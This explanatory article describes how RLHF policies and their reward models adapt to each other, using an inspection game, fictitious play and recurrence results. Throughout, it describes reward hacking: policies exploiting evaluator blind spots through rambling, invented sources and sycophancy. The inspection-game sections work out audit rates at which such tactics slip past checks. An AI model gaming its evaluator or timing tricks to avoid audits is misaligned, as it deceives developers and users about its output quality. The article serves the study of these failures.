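# How policies and their evaluators adapt to each other in iterated and online feedback training

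## What happens when the evaluator is retrained on the policy's own outputs?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People called raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well on those predictions. The language model is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The evaluator is whatever produces the training score, which here is the second network.

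In the simplest setup, developers train the evaluator once and then leave it fixed. Many now retrain it during policy training, using new judgments of the policy's current outputs, so the policy and evaluator keep learning from each other. Both the reasons for retraining and the limits on what it can fix follow from how the score is produced.

### From comparisons to a score

Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the position might have changed since its last update. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The training record consists of the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice.

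To turn many such records into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each answer gets a number r, its reward, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. Because the formula uses only gaps, adding ten points to every answer's reward changes nothing, and a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

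The reward model is the network that produces these numbers. It is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer, which predicted the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the raters' choices.

Then comes policy optimisation. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises has a second term:

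average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage of training. The objective penalises this divergence, with a strength set by τ, because the reward model is imperfect and a policy that drifts far enough will reach responses that the reward model scores wrongly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works from the exact solution to this problem, in which an ideal optimiser multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one.

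### Why a fixed reward model stops working

Suppose that raters compare answers of about 100 and 200 words and pick the longer one 73 percent of the time, because it contains more of what they wanted to know. A reward model could fit these data perfectly by giving one point per hundred words. Suppose also that the reference policy produces a rambling 900-word answer once in a thousand tries, and that raters never saw one. The reward model would give that answer nine points, even though raters would dislike it.

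Suppose the reference policy writes 100 words half the time, writes 200 words nearly all the rest, and rambles in the few remaining cases. With τ = 1, the exact solution is a policy that rambles 62 percent of the time. Raising τ to 2 reduces rambling to 4 percent, but it also weakens the useful shift toward 200-word answers, as the ratio of 200-word to 100-word answers falls from 2.7 to 1.6. The penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference, whether the change is good or bad.

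This reward model is consistent with the original comparisons. It fails because its scores were too high in a region with no comparisons, and training moved the policy there to get those scores. This is overoptimisation, training past the point where a higher evaluator score still means better outputs.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labeled by the gold model, then trained policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. In best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the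 square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimizing past that point lowers it.

A KL penalty did little to help in the researchers' reinforcement learning runs. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so adding it had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings.

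Collecting more comparisons that don't use the trained policy's outputs helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The KL divergence worth allowing therefore grows only with log M. Their experiments ran from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a five-hundredfold increase that about doubles log M. However, their proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs for comparison knows nothing about which answers are good. Training has already selected the policy's outputs by estimated quality, so the theorem doesn't cover judgments of those outputs. The paper leaves adaptive collection to future work.

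### The loop, step by step

Iterated feedback training involves judging the trained policy's outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) present the procedure as an algorithm in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, outlined below.

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. Raters, or a gold evaluator in their place, pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers retrain the reward model, either on the judgments from every round so far (pooled data) or only on the newest ones (latest-round data).
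4. They train the policy against the new reward model, starting from the original reference policy or from wherever the previous round ended, and go back to step 1.

In the example, raters in the second round compare 900-word answers with 200-word ones and reject the long ones. The retrained reward model can no longer fit its data by adding a point per hundred words, so rambling stops raising the reward. The next round of policy training then favors whatever else the new reward model overrates, which might be bullet points or compliments, and raters' judgments don't correct that until the following round.

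*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) stresses that the policy also determines what its evaluator learns from, because the reward model's next training set is a sample of the policy's current behavior. Once the policy stops rambling, for example, the latest round of judgments contains no rambling responses, so a reward model trained only on them gets no evidence that rambling is bad. Pooling data across rounds keeps the earlier judgments against rambling in the training set.

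Reinforcement learning from human preferences has included this kind of retraining from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using human comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. The agents kept acting while people compared clips and the reward predictor was updated. As a test, they also ran a version that gathered all its comparisons at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The predictor had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent had maximised that part. They concluded that human feedback has to be interwoven with learning.

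Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the loop to a chat assistant at Anthropic. They wanted to improve the reward model's calibration, meaning how closely its predicted preference rates match those of raters. Its accuracy dropped on pairs in which both answers scored high. To test how this affected training, they split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised policies against one and scored them with the other. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one the policies were optimised against gave higher scores.

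They attributed this to a lack of data at the high end. To collect more, they gave their best current policies to crowdworkers, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and trained new reward models and policies, roughly once a week for about five weeks. Because this kind of training makes a policy's outputs less varied, they deployed several snapshots at once. In a controlled test, they compared a policy trained on about 44,000 comparisons from early models with one trained on an equally large mixture that included the newer data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, but their ratings of the improving policies still did not match the reward models' predictions.

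### Three versions of the loop

Bai and colleagues retrained their reward model in rounds. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey, treats "Iterated-RLHF" and "Online-RLHF" as the same thing, but it helps to reserve "iterated" for separate rounds and "online" for a loop that runs continuously or at short intervals. Rounds are slow and expensive because people have to label data for each one, and between labelings the policy trains for a long time against a fixed evaluator. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, each round contained 6,000 steps of policy training.

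A second version updates an AI judge or its instructions while the policy trains. The instructions are often a rubric, a checklist of criteria for marking an answer. Rewriting a rubric needs no new human labels, so it can happen many times within one run. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to research questions and write up the findings, uses rubrics that change along with the policy. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, DR Tulu keeps adding negative rules that describe new tricks as they appear in training.

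*CARE* (2026) distinguishes two faults that such updates must deal with, loopholes in existing criteria and new tricks that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects that rubrics of this kind always lag behind the policy because they adapt only to behavior it has already produced. If the same AI judge keeps applying the rubric, its biases also remain in the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI feedback in general, where the policy's target becomes one model's approximation of human values, including that model's biases.

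In the remaining version, the feedback comes from live users. They may rate answers outright, but their behavior can also serve as feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions asking for another answer, closing the tab and writing an angry message. The company can train a reward model on this feedback or use it more directly as the score, at whatever interval it chooses. Unlike hired raters, users have no instructions to follow and are judging answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that flattery earns more reward when people judge answers to their own questions, because those who hold a mistaken belief will tend to favor the answer that shares it.

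### Errors of the reward model and errors of the raters

All three versions allow rater-directed behavior, which raises the evaluator's score without improving performance on the task. No one has to intend it, since training reinforces whatever scores well. The 900-word ramble is one example. In another, Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. The researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. A policy trained on such judgments can score higher by inventing sources.

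In a training log, rambling and invented sources would look alike, since both show up as a rising score. They have different causes, and the difference is easiest to see by splitting the evaluator's total error in two:

score − true quality = (score − raters' opinion) + (raters' opinion − true quality)

The first bracket is the reward model's error about the raters. New labels are new samples of the raters' opinion, so they can reduce this error, at least for the kinds of answer the policy currently produces. The second bracket is the raters' own error. New labels repeat it, and a better reward model reproduces it more faithfully. A new round of judgments therefore stops the rambling but adds more comparisons in which raters prefer the answers with dead links.

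Shapira and colleagues work out the second bracket for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to match the raters exactly, which removes the first bracket. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they take every pair of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them, and average the log-odds that raters choose the one that agrees. If that average is positive, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing than for correcting, and a small amount of optimisation makes the policy agree more often. Agreement can win most of the pairs without making the average positive, because a few corrections that win overwhelmingly can outweigh many that lose narrowly.

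They then checked whether publicly available reward models were tilted towards answers that endorse a user's mistake. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts as n grew, and less common on the others. This confirms that optimisation shifts answers in the direction the reward model favours. It is weaker evidence about the tilt's source, since real reward models learn from limited data and their errors may account for some of the 30 to 40 percent.

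The cause of a single error can be just as hard to identify. The reward models that Bai and colleagues trained scored a fluent account of American presidential elections much higher than a plain admission of ignorance, even though the account put the total number of electors at 270 instead of 538. Researchers had written the account by hand, and the reward models had been trained only on text from language models, so the unfamiliar source may explain the mistake. But crowdworkers who do not check links might not have checked the number of electors either. Researchers would have to ask them to find out whether new labels could have helped.

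Wolf and colleagues ask whether iteration resolves overoptimisation, postpones it, or lets it keep returning in different forms. If the reward model is at fault, any of these can happen, because a repair may hold or may only shift the policy to another answer that the evaluator overrates. If the raters are at fault, retraining alone doesn't remove the incentive to exploit their errors. Wang and colleagues are pessimistic about both cases, arguing that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often settle on the weaknesses they share.

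## In what sense is the training loop a game?

Game theory describes a situation by its players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. The feedback loop fits this description once developers start retraining the evaluator. One player is the policy. Its action is a way of answering, and its payoff is the score minus the KL penalty. The other player is the evaluator, whose action is a way of scoring. The right payoff for the evaluator is less obvious, and formal models of the loop differ on it.

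The loop counts as a game because each side's payoff depends on the other side's action. With a frozen reward model, training the policy is an ordinary optimisation problem. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies a method as "non-game" if it trains a policy against a fixed opponent, and as a game if both sides move. Most models treat raters' judgments as data, so raters are not players, although the survey also covers models in which people misreport their preferences to influence the result.

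The training loop is a repeated game only in a limited sense. In a textbook repeated game, players add up their payoffs over many rounds, so they may accept less now to get more later. Standard policy training maximises the score from the current evaluator without accounting for later rounds. The loop is therefore closer to a one-round game that two sides play repeatedly, adjusting after each round.

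### Best response, equilibrium, leader and follower

A best response is the action that does best against what the other side is currently doing. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter that stays in place for many months. The spammers' best response is to write the emails most likely to get past that filter. Similarly, long training against a frozen reward model pushes a policy towards its best response to that model.

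An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both keep right are in equilibrium, because either would cause a crash by moving left alone. Both keeping left is another equilibrium, so a game can have more than one.

Some games have no equilibrium in which each side always does the same thing. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) gives the example of a penalty kick. A goalkeeper who knew that the kicker always shot left would always dive left, and the kicker would then do better by shooting right. In equilibrium, both players use a mixed strategy, choosing at random with set probabilities. A policy already picks its answers this way, so it can use a tactic in a quarter of them without a separate mechanism to choose which ones.

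In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. In matching pennies, the standard example, two people each show a coin. One takes both coins if the faces match, and the other takes both if they differ.

Sometimes one side, the leader, commits to an action before the other side, the follower, chooses. This is a Stackelberg game. Zrnic and colleagues describe a bank, the leader, that bases its lending on credit scores, after which applicants, the followers, sign up for many credit cards to raise their scores. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will respond as well as it can. Which side leads can depend on how often each one updates.

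### An inspection game

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying a rule they would gain by breaking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the theory from its beginnings in arms control in the 1960s to its later use in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

It also suits the invented web addresses from the previous section, which raters rewarded because they rarely opened the links. Suppose the policy can either answer honestly or invent a source, and the evaluator can pay someone to open the links. With illustrative payoffs, an honest answer scores 2, while an invented source scores 3 if nobody checks and 0 if somebody does. The evaluator loses 1 whenever it checks and 4 whenever an invented source goes unchecked. Each cell below lists the policy's payoff first.

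| | Evaluator checks | Evaluator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Invented source | 0, −1 | 3, −4 |

No cell of the payoff table is an equilibrium. If the evaluator never checks, the policy does best by always inventing sources. The evaluator then does best by checking everything, which makes honesty the policy's best response. But checking honest answers wastes money, so the evaluator does best by not checking again. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calls this a circular preference structure, and the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.

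To find it, let t be the share of answers that use the tactic and c the share that the evaluator checks. The policy gets 2 from an honest answer and 3(1 − c) on average from an invented source. If one of these were larger, the policy would gain by shifting towards it, so at equilibrium they must be equal:

2 = 3(1 − c), which gives c = 1/3

The evaluator pays 1 for a check. Skipping the check costs 4 whenever the answer uses the tactic, or 4t on average. Setting these equal gives

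1 = 4t, which gives t = 1/4

So the policy invents sources in a quarter of its answers, and the evaluator checks a third of all its answers. One answer in six therefore contains an invented source that the evaluator doesn't catch.

The policy's payoffs determined the checking rate, and the evaluator's payoffs determined the tactic rate. A harsher punishment for the policy therefore lowers the checking rate and leaves the tactic rate unchanged. If an invented source scores −1 when a check catches it, instead of 0, the policy's condition becomes 2 = 3(1 − c) − c, so c falls to 1/4. The evaluator's condition hasn't changed, so the tactic rate remains 1/4. Reducing the evaluator's loss from each check does lower the tactic rate, as one might have expected punishment to do. If a check subtracts only 0.4 from the evaluator's payoff, the evaluator's condition becomes 0.4 = 4t and the tactic rate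 falls to 1/10.

| | Answers using the tactic | Answers checked | Tactic used and not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Harsher penalty | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| Cheaper check | 1/10 | 1/3 | 1/15 |

The harsher penalty slightly increases the number of invented sources that get through, since the tactic is as common as before and checks are rarer.

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, derived this result for criminals and police, and concluded that reducing crime requires changing the payoffs of the police. The result depends on the inspector adjusting to the penalty. If the evaluator kept checking a third of answers after the penalty rose, an invented source would earn 3 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3, or about 1.67, which is less than the 2 for honesty, so the policy would do best to stop inventing sources. Older economic models of crime assumed a fixed chance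 of being caught in this way. A developer should therefore get the deterrent effect by fixing the audit rate in advance, but should expect violations to return if the audit budget is cut whenever they look rare.

Experiments with people support part of the theory. Rauhut and Junker had 196 subjects play an inspection game for 30 periods, in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. Stealing gained 5 points, and the penalty for being caught was 6 points in one condition and 25 in the other. In equilibrium, theft would occur half the time in both conditions, and inspections would fall from 83 to 20 percent under the higher penalty. The higher penalty reduced inspections, though by less than predicted, but it also reduced theft. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, varied the incentive to inspect in an experiment with 200 subjects.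 Stronger incentives reduced theft, as predicted, but they also increased inspections, which should not have changed under the theory.

In both experiments, changing one side's incentives moved the other side in the predicted direction. People also responded directly to their own incentives, which they would not do at equilibrium. They may not have reached equilibrium, since *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) found that people learn slowly in inspection games. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a paper on tax evasion, raises the more basic objection that Tsebelis's result is misleading because the payoffs are not independent of each other. That would also be a problem in training. For example, a harsher penalty for bad links might make the policy cite fewer real sources, which would change the payoff for an honest answer.

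### Why the game needs no intention

The derivation does not require the policy to know it is being inspected. The policy's average score is 2(1 − t) + 3(1 − c)t, which has a slope of 1 − 3c with respect to t. A gradient update moves t in the direction that raises the score, so the tactic becomes more common when the evaluator checks less than a third of answers and rarer when it checks more. The evaluator's average loss is c + 4t(1 − c), which has a slope of 1 − 4t with respect to c. An update that lowers this loss increases checking when the tactic appears in more than a quarter of answers and reduces checking when it appears in less than a quarter.

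Both slopes are zero only at t = 1/4 and c = 1/3, the equilibrium found above. The game describes the forces on each side as long as that side follows its own payoff, although the updates may circle the equilibrium instead of reaching it. Wang and colleagues document that some models reason about how developers will use their answers in training, but the equilibrium would be the same if none did.

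Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, carry out a similar analysis for a policy with many parameters. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, accepts or rejects each response. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. Both kinds of accepted response earn a reward of 1, so nothing in the objective distinguishes them. The share of errors among accepted responses grows exactly when

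(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

G stands for correct responses, H for accepted errors, and N for rejected responses. Each s is the gradient of its group's log-probability, the direction in parameter space that increases the group's probability fastest. The share of errors among accepted responses is q.

The term containing q is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to how common they are, so if the gradients stay the same, more common errors get a stronger push. The other term can be positive or negative. It is positive when changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct responses. If it is negative enough, the share of errors shrinks. When Moya and colleagues trained a language model against an imperfect checker, the model's reward rose while its correctness fell.

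Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor can't tell from the training record whether the checker accepts errors, even if the record includes every prompt, response, reward and gradient. The record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. Running the same checker again would therefore not count as a check in the inspection game. A check needs information that the score does not contain, such as whether a link works. Moya and colleagues get this information from audits that reveal whether particular accepted responses are correct. In their experiments, auditing only some of the responses reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

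### Does the evaluator oppose the policy?

Formal models of the loop differ mainly in the evaluator's payoff. In a min-max model, the evaluator's payoff is the reverse of the policy's. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) is an example, inspired by generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images or text and another learns to tell them from real ones. It uses a set of "golden" answers that annotators provide for some prompts, and both sides act on the gap

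average reward of the policy's answers − average reward of the golden answers

The policy is trained to raise this gap and the reward model to lower it. They take turns, each training for one pass through its data while the other stays fixed. The policy has the usual KL penalty, and a second KL penalty keeps the reward model's predictions near human preferences. In practice, the reward model learns from two sets of pairs. One contains ordinary human comparisons. The other pairs each golden answer with an answer from the current policy and always labels the golden one as better, so this set needs no new human judgments.

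If the policy's answers had the same distribution as the golden ones, the gap would be zero whatever the reward model did. If the policy has a habit that the golden answers lack, such as writing 900 words, the reward model can use it to lower the policy's score. But it can't use flattery to tell the two apart if the golden answers also contain flattery. The method also penalises policy answers that are as good as the golden ones, because all policy answers get the same label regardless of quality. The human comparisons counteract this. Golden answers are expensive and few, so the researchers had to give the comparisons more weight to avoid overfitting. The reward model is therefore trained partly to score the policy's answers below the golden ones and partly to predict human judgments. In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness data, this training improved both the policy and the reward model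 over common alternatives that used the same amount of preference data.

Two-level models give the evaluator no reason to oppose anyone. Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower:

- The policy maximises its score under the reward model r*, minus the KL penalty.
- r* is the reward model with the smallest prediction error on the policy's own answers.

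Treating the policy as the leader is reasonable when developers train the reward model nearly to convergence between policy updates, so that it adapts to each policy before the next update. Other researchers treat the reward model as the leader. In either case, a rise in the policy's score doesn't worsen the reward model's own objective as long as its predictions remain accurate.

If raters like flattery, a reward model that scores it highly is predicting them correctly, and neither it nor the policy gains by changing. Flattery can therefore be part of an equilibrium in a two-level model, even with unlimited data. Training pushes the reward model to correct its errors about the raters, such as a high score for rambling they dislike, but nothing in the two-level model pushes the raters to correct their own errors.

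In the inspection game, the evaluator loses 4 when an invented source passes, even if no rater noticed it. A reward model trained on comparisons has no term for this loss in its objective. The harm falls on users and developers, and it affects training only if a developer decides to pay for checks. The inspection game is therefore better read as a game between the policy and the people who run the evaluator.

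Wang and colleagues recommend adversarial models over passive retraining, to keep the policy and the evaluator from settling on shared weaknesses. But *Adversarial Preference Optimization* also brings in outside information, the golden answers. If those contained mistakes that raters favor, training the evaluator against the policy would not remove them.

In much of the research that describes alignment as a game, the evaluator is not a player. Cai and colleagues explain that in the usual setup, two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that its answer is preferred. These probabilities add up to one, so subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum. Without the KL penalty, an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. This is useful when preferences are cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating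 A, because no single score can then rank the answers. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the leader is a policy that answers first, and the follower is a policy that sees the answer and refines it. The leader gains nothing from randomising, since the follower responds to the actual answer. Randomising matters in the inspection game because the evaluator must decide whether to check before it knows what the answer contains. In games between two policies, the preference data determine the payoffs, so the convergence theorems for these games don't show what happens when the scoring also changes.

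### Where the analogy is weak

The "payoffs" in this game are a loss that training reduces for the reward model and a score that it raises for the policy, not preferences that either model holds. One common argument for expecting an equilibrium is that rational players would foresee each other's moves and reason their way to it. That argument doesn't apply here, so the loop can reach an equilibrium only through its updates.

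Even the best response can be hard to define. Gauthier and colleagues assume that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, but they acknowledge that this fails for large neural networks. Many versions of such a network can fit the same judgments equally well yet score unjudged answers differently, and which version training produces depends on factors that the game leaves out. Cai and colleagues set out what game theory can formally guarantee in alignment, and under which assumptions, to avoid overstating its role.

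The interests of the two sides also partly coincide. In the inspection game, moving from an unchecked invented source to an unchecked honest answer lowers the policy's payoff by 1 and raises the evaluator's by 4. The payoffs in the four cells add up to 2, 1, −1 and −1, rather than to zero in every cell, as in a zero-sum game. Everyone benefits when raters like a good answer and the reward model scores it correctly. Theorems about zero-sum games apply to min-max models, but applying them to the whole loop would exaggerate the conflict.

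The table has two rows for the policy, but a real policy chooses among more possible answers than anyone could list. Adding one row can change the result. Suppose that the policy can also flatter the user, which scores 2.5, and that opening links does nothing to detect flattery. Honesty now always scores less than flattery, so the policy stops giving honest answers. It invents sources in a quarter of its answers, as before, and flatters in the other three quarters. The evaluator checks only one answer in six, because that is enough to make inventing sources no better than flattery. An evaluator that tracked only invented sources would find the same rate as before with half as many checks, and would miss that honest answers had fallen from three quarters to none. The equilibrium of a small game is therefore a poor guide to the total amount of rater-directed behavior, because it covers only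 the tactics that someone thought to include.

Developers can change the game between rounds. The methods Wang and colleagues list include retraining reward models, rewriting the principles that AI judges apply, using stronger judges and adding adversarial examples. In the inspection game, a new kind of check would add a column to the payoff table, and a check that used fewer resources would change a payoff. Unlike tax inspectors, who can't reset taxpayers, developers can also discard a policy and go back to an earlier version.

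## When does mutual adaptation cycle, and when does it settle?

At the equilibrium of the inspection game, the policy invents sources in a quarter of its answers and the evaluator checks a third of all answers. Whether training reaches this equilibrium depends on how much each side changes in each update and on which past answers the evaluator learns from.

In the most extreme case, the policy reaches its best response before each retraining of the evaluator. Round 1 begins without checks, so the policy invents a source in every answer and the evaluator loses 4 per answer. If developers then retrain the evaluator on data from the latest round, those data contain only invented sources, and the new evaluator checks every answer. The policy's best response is now honesty, so in round 2 the evaluator loses 1 per answer to checks that find nothing. The latest data then contain only honest answers,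 so checking looks wasteful, the retrained evaluator stops doing it, and round 3 repeats round 1. The policy invents sources every second round, and the evaluator's average loss is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 per answer.

With pooled data, the evaluator checks as long as invented sources make up more than a quarter of all answers collected so far. Their share is 100 percent after round 1, then falls to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 after the honest rounds 2, 3 and 4. At a quarter, checking no longer lowers the expected loss, so the evaluator stops and the policy invents sources again in round 5. The pattern repeats every four rounds, with an average loss of (4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75 per round.

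| | Tactic rate | Checking rate | Average cost to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-round data | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Pooled data | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.75 |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

Pooling lowers the tactic to its equilibrium rate, but the cost stays well above 1. The policy always trains against the evaluator that will score it, so it invents sources only in rounds without checks. The evaluator therefore never catches the invented sources, whereas at equilibrium it would catch a third of them. Measuring behavior only in rounds 2 to 4 would also wrongly suggest that retraining had eliminated the tactic.

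### Pooled data and fictitious play

Game theorists have long studied fictitious play, in which a player responds to the whole record of an opponent's behavior. As described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, the player counts how often the opponent has taken each action, treats those frequencies as a fixed strategy, and plays the best response to it. It is called fictitious because the player pretends the opponent's strategy is fixed, when the opponent is adapting too. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, the frequencies converge to an equilibrium.

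*Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) applies fictitious play to generative adversarial networks by training each of the two networks against a mixture of the other's past versions. One of its examples closely resembles the inspection game. The generator has to imitate data made up of ones and zeros, in which a one appears a quarter of the time. When it trains to a best response against the latest discriminator, it alternates between producing only ones and only zeros. When both networks train against all past versions of each other, the generator still switches, but the average of its outputs converges to the right proportion of ones.

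Methods for training game-playing programs also store past experience or old policies. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for learning in games, includes a neural version of fictitious play that trains a player's average policy on a uniform sample of past experience. *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (2019) freezes old policies and keeps them in use, which also stops a network from losing skills it learned against earlier opponents.

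The link to pooled preference data is an inference from these cases. Wolf and colleagues, who compare ways of combining judgments across rounds, attribute the advantage of pooling to the larger training set. The analogy is also incomplete, because in fictitious play both sides respond to a record of the other's past play, whereas in pooled retraining the policy still trains against the newest reward model. To complete the analogy, the policy would have to train against the average of all past reward models, an option Wolf and colleagues tested. In the inspection game, the checking rate would then approach a third and the average cost would approach 1.

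That last claim uses a theorem about zero-sum games. The inspection game isn't zero-sum, but the theorem still applies because a player's choice depends only on the difference between the payoffs of its own actions. The policy gains 1 − 3c by using the tactic and the evaluator gains 4t − 1 by checking, where t is again the tactic rate and c the checking rate. Multiplying these by 4 and 3 gives 4 − 12c and 12t − 3, which doesn't change which action is better. A zero-sum game in which the policy receives 4t + 3c − 12tc and the evaluator loses the same amount has exactly these differences. The results below for gradual learning carry over for the same reason.

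### Small steps circle the equilibrium

Best responses jump between extremes, so one might hope that smaller steps would find the middle. The standard test is a game with payoff xy, in which one side chooses x to raise the payoff and the other chooses y to lower it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. Suppose both sides take a gradient step of size Δ at the same time:

x → x + Δy  and  y → y − Δx

The new squared distance from equilibrium is

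(x + Δy)² + (y − Δx)² = (1 + Δ²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + Δ²). Ge and colleagues use this example to show that play fails to converge no matter how small the step size is. With Δ = 0.1, the distance grows by half a percent per step, and by a factor of 1.64 over 100 steps.

In the limit of infinitely small steps, the distance from equilibrium stays constant. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, show that gradient learning in matching pennies then obeys the same equations as a mass on a spring without friction, which never comes to rest. One player's strategy corresponds to the position of the mass, the other's to its momentum, and the squared distance from equilibrium to the energy.

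The usual RLHF loop updates the two sides in turn instead of together. In the xy game, this removes the outward spiral. If y moves after x and responds to its new value, the quantity x² + Δxy + y² never changes, so play keeps circling at roughly the same distance from the equilibrium.

### The recurrence theorem

Circling also occurs beyond the xy game. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that it occurs under a large family of learning rules known as "follow the regularised leader". A player using such a rule adds up what each action would have earned so far, then picks the mixed strategy that maximizes the expected total minus a penalty h, which favors mixing over extreme choices. One choice of h gives the multiplicative weights rule, which raises an action's probability whenever it earns more than the player's current average.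 All these rules are no-regret, meaning that a player's average result approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight.

The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, and it assumes that learning runs in continuous time. From almost every starting point, play returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where it began, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

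The proof uses two facts about a region of possible starting points, each described by the players' running payoff differences. First, the region changes shape during play but keeps its volume, because a player's payoff differences depend on the opponent's strategy and not on the player's own. The region therefore can't shrink to a point. Second, a certain quantity stays constant along each path, which keeps the payoff differences bounded. A region of constant volume that moves forever in a bounded space has to overlap its earlier positions.

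In the inspection game, if both sides use multiplicative weights at the same speed, the constant quantity is

t(1 − t)³ · c(1 − c)²

The conserved quantity is highest at the equilibrium, where the tactic rate t is 1/4 and the checking rate c is 1/3, so play that starts anywhere else never reaches the equilibrium. If the policy initially uses the tactic in half of its answers and the evaluator checks a third, the tactic rate swings between 50 and 8 percent forever, while the checking rate swings between 63 and 11 percent.

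The tactic and checking rates still average to their equilibrium values over a full cycle. Under multiplicative weights, the log-odds of the tactic, log(t/(1 − t)), change at the rate 1 − 3c, where c is the checking rate. They return to their starting value after a full cycle, so 1 − 3c must average zero and the checking rate must average exactly a third. The same argument applied to the evaluator gives an average tactic rate of a quarter. The evaluator's average loss over a cycle is 1, the same as at equilibrium, so gradual adaptation avoids the extra loss from full best responses even though it never settles.

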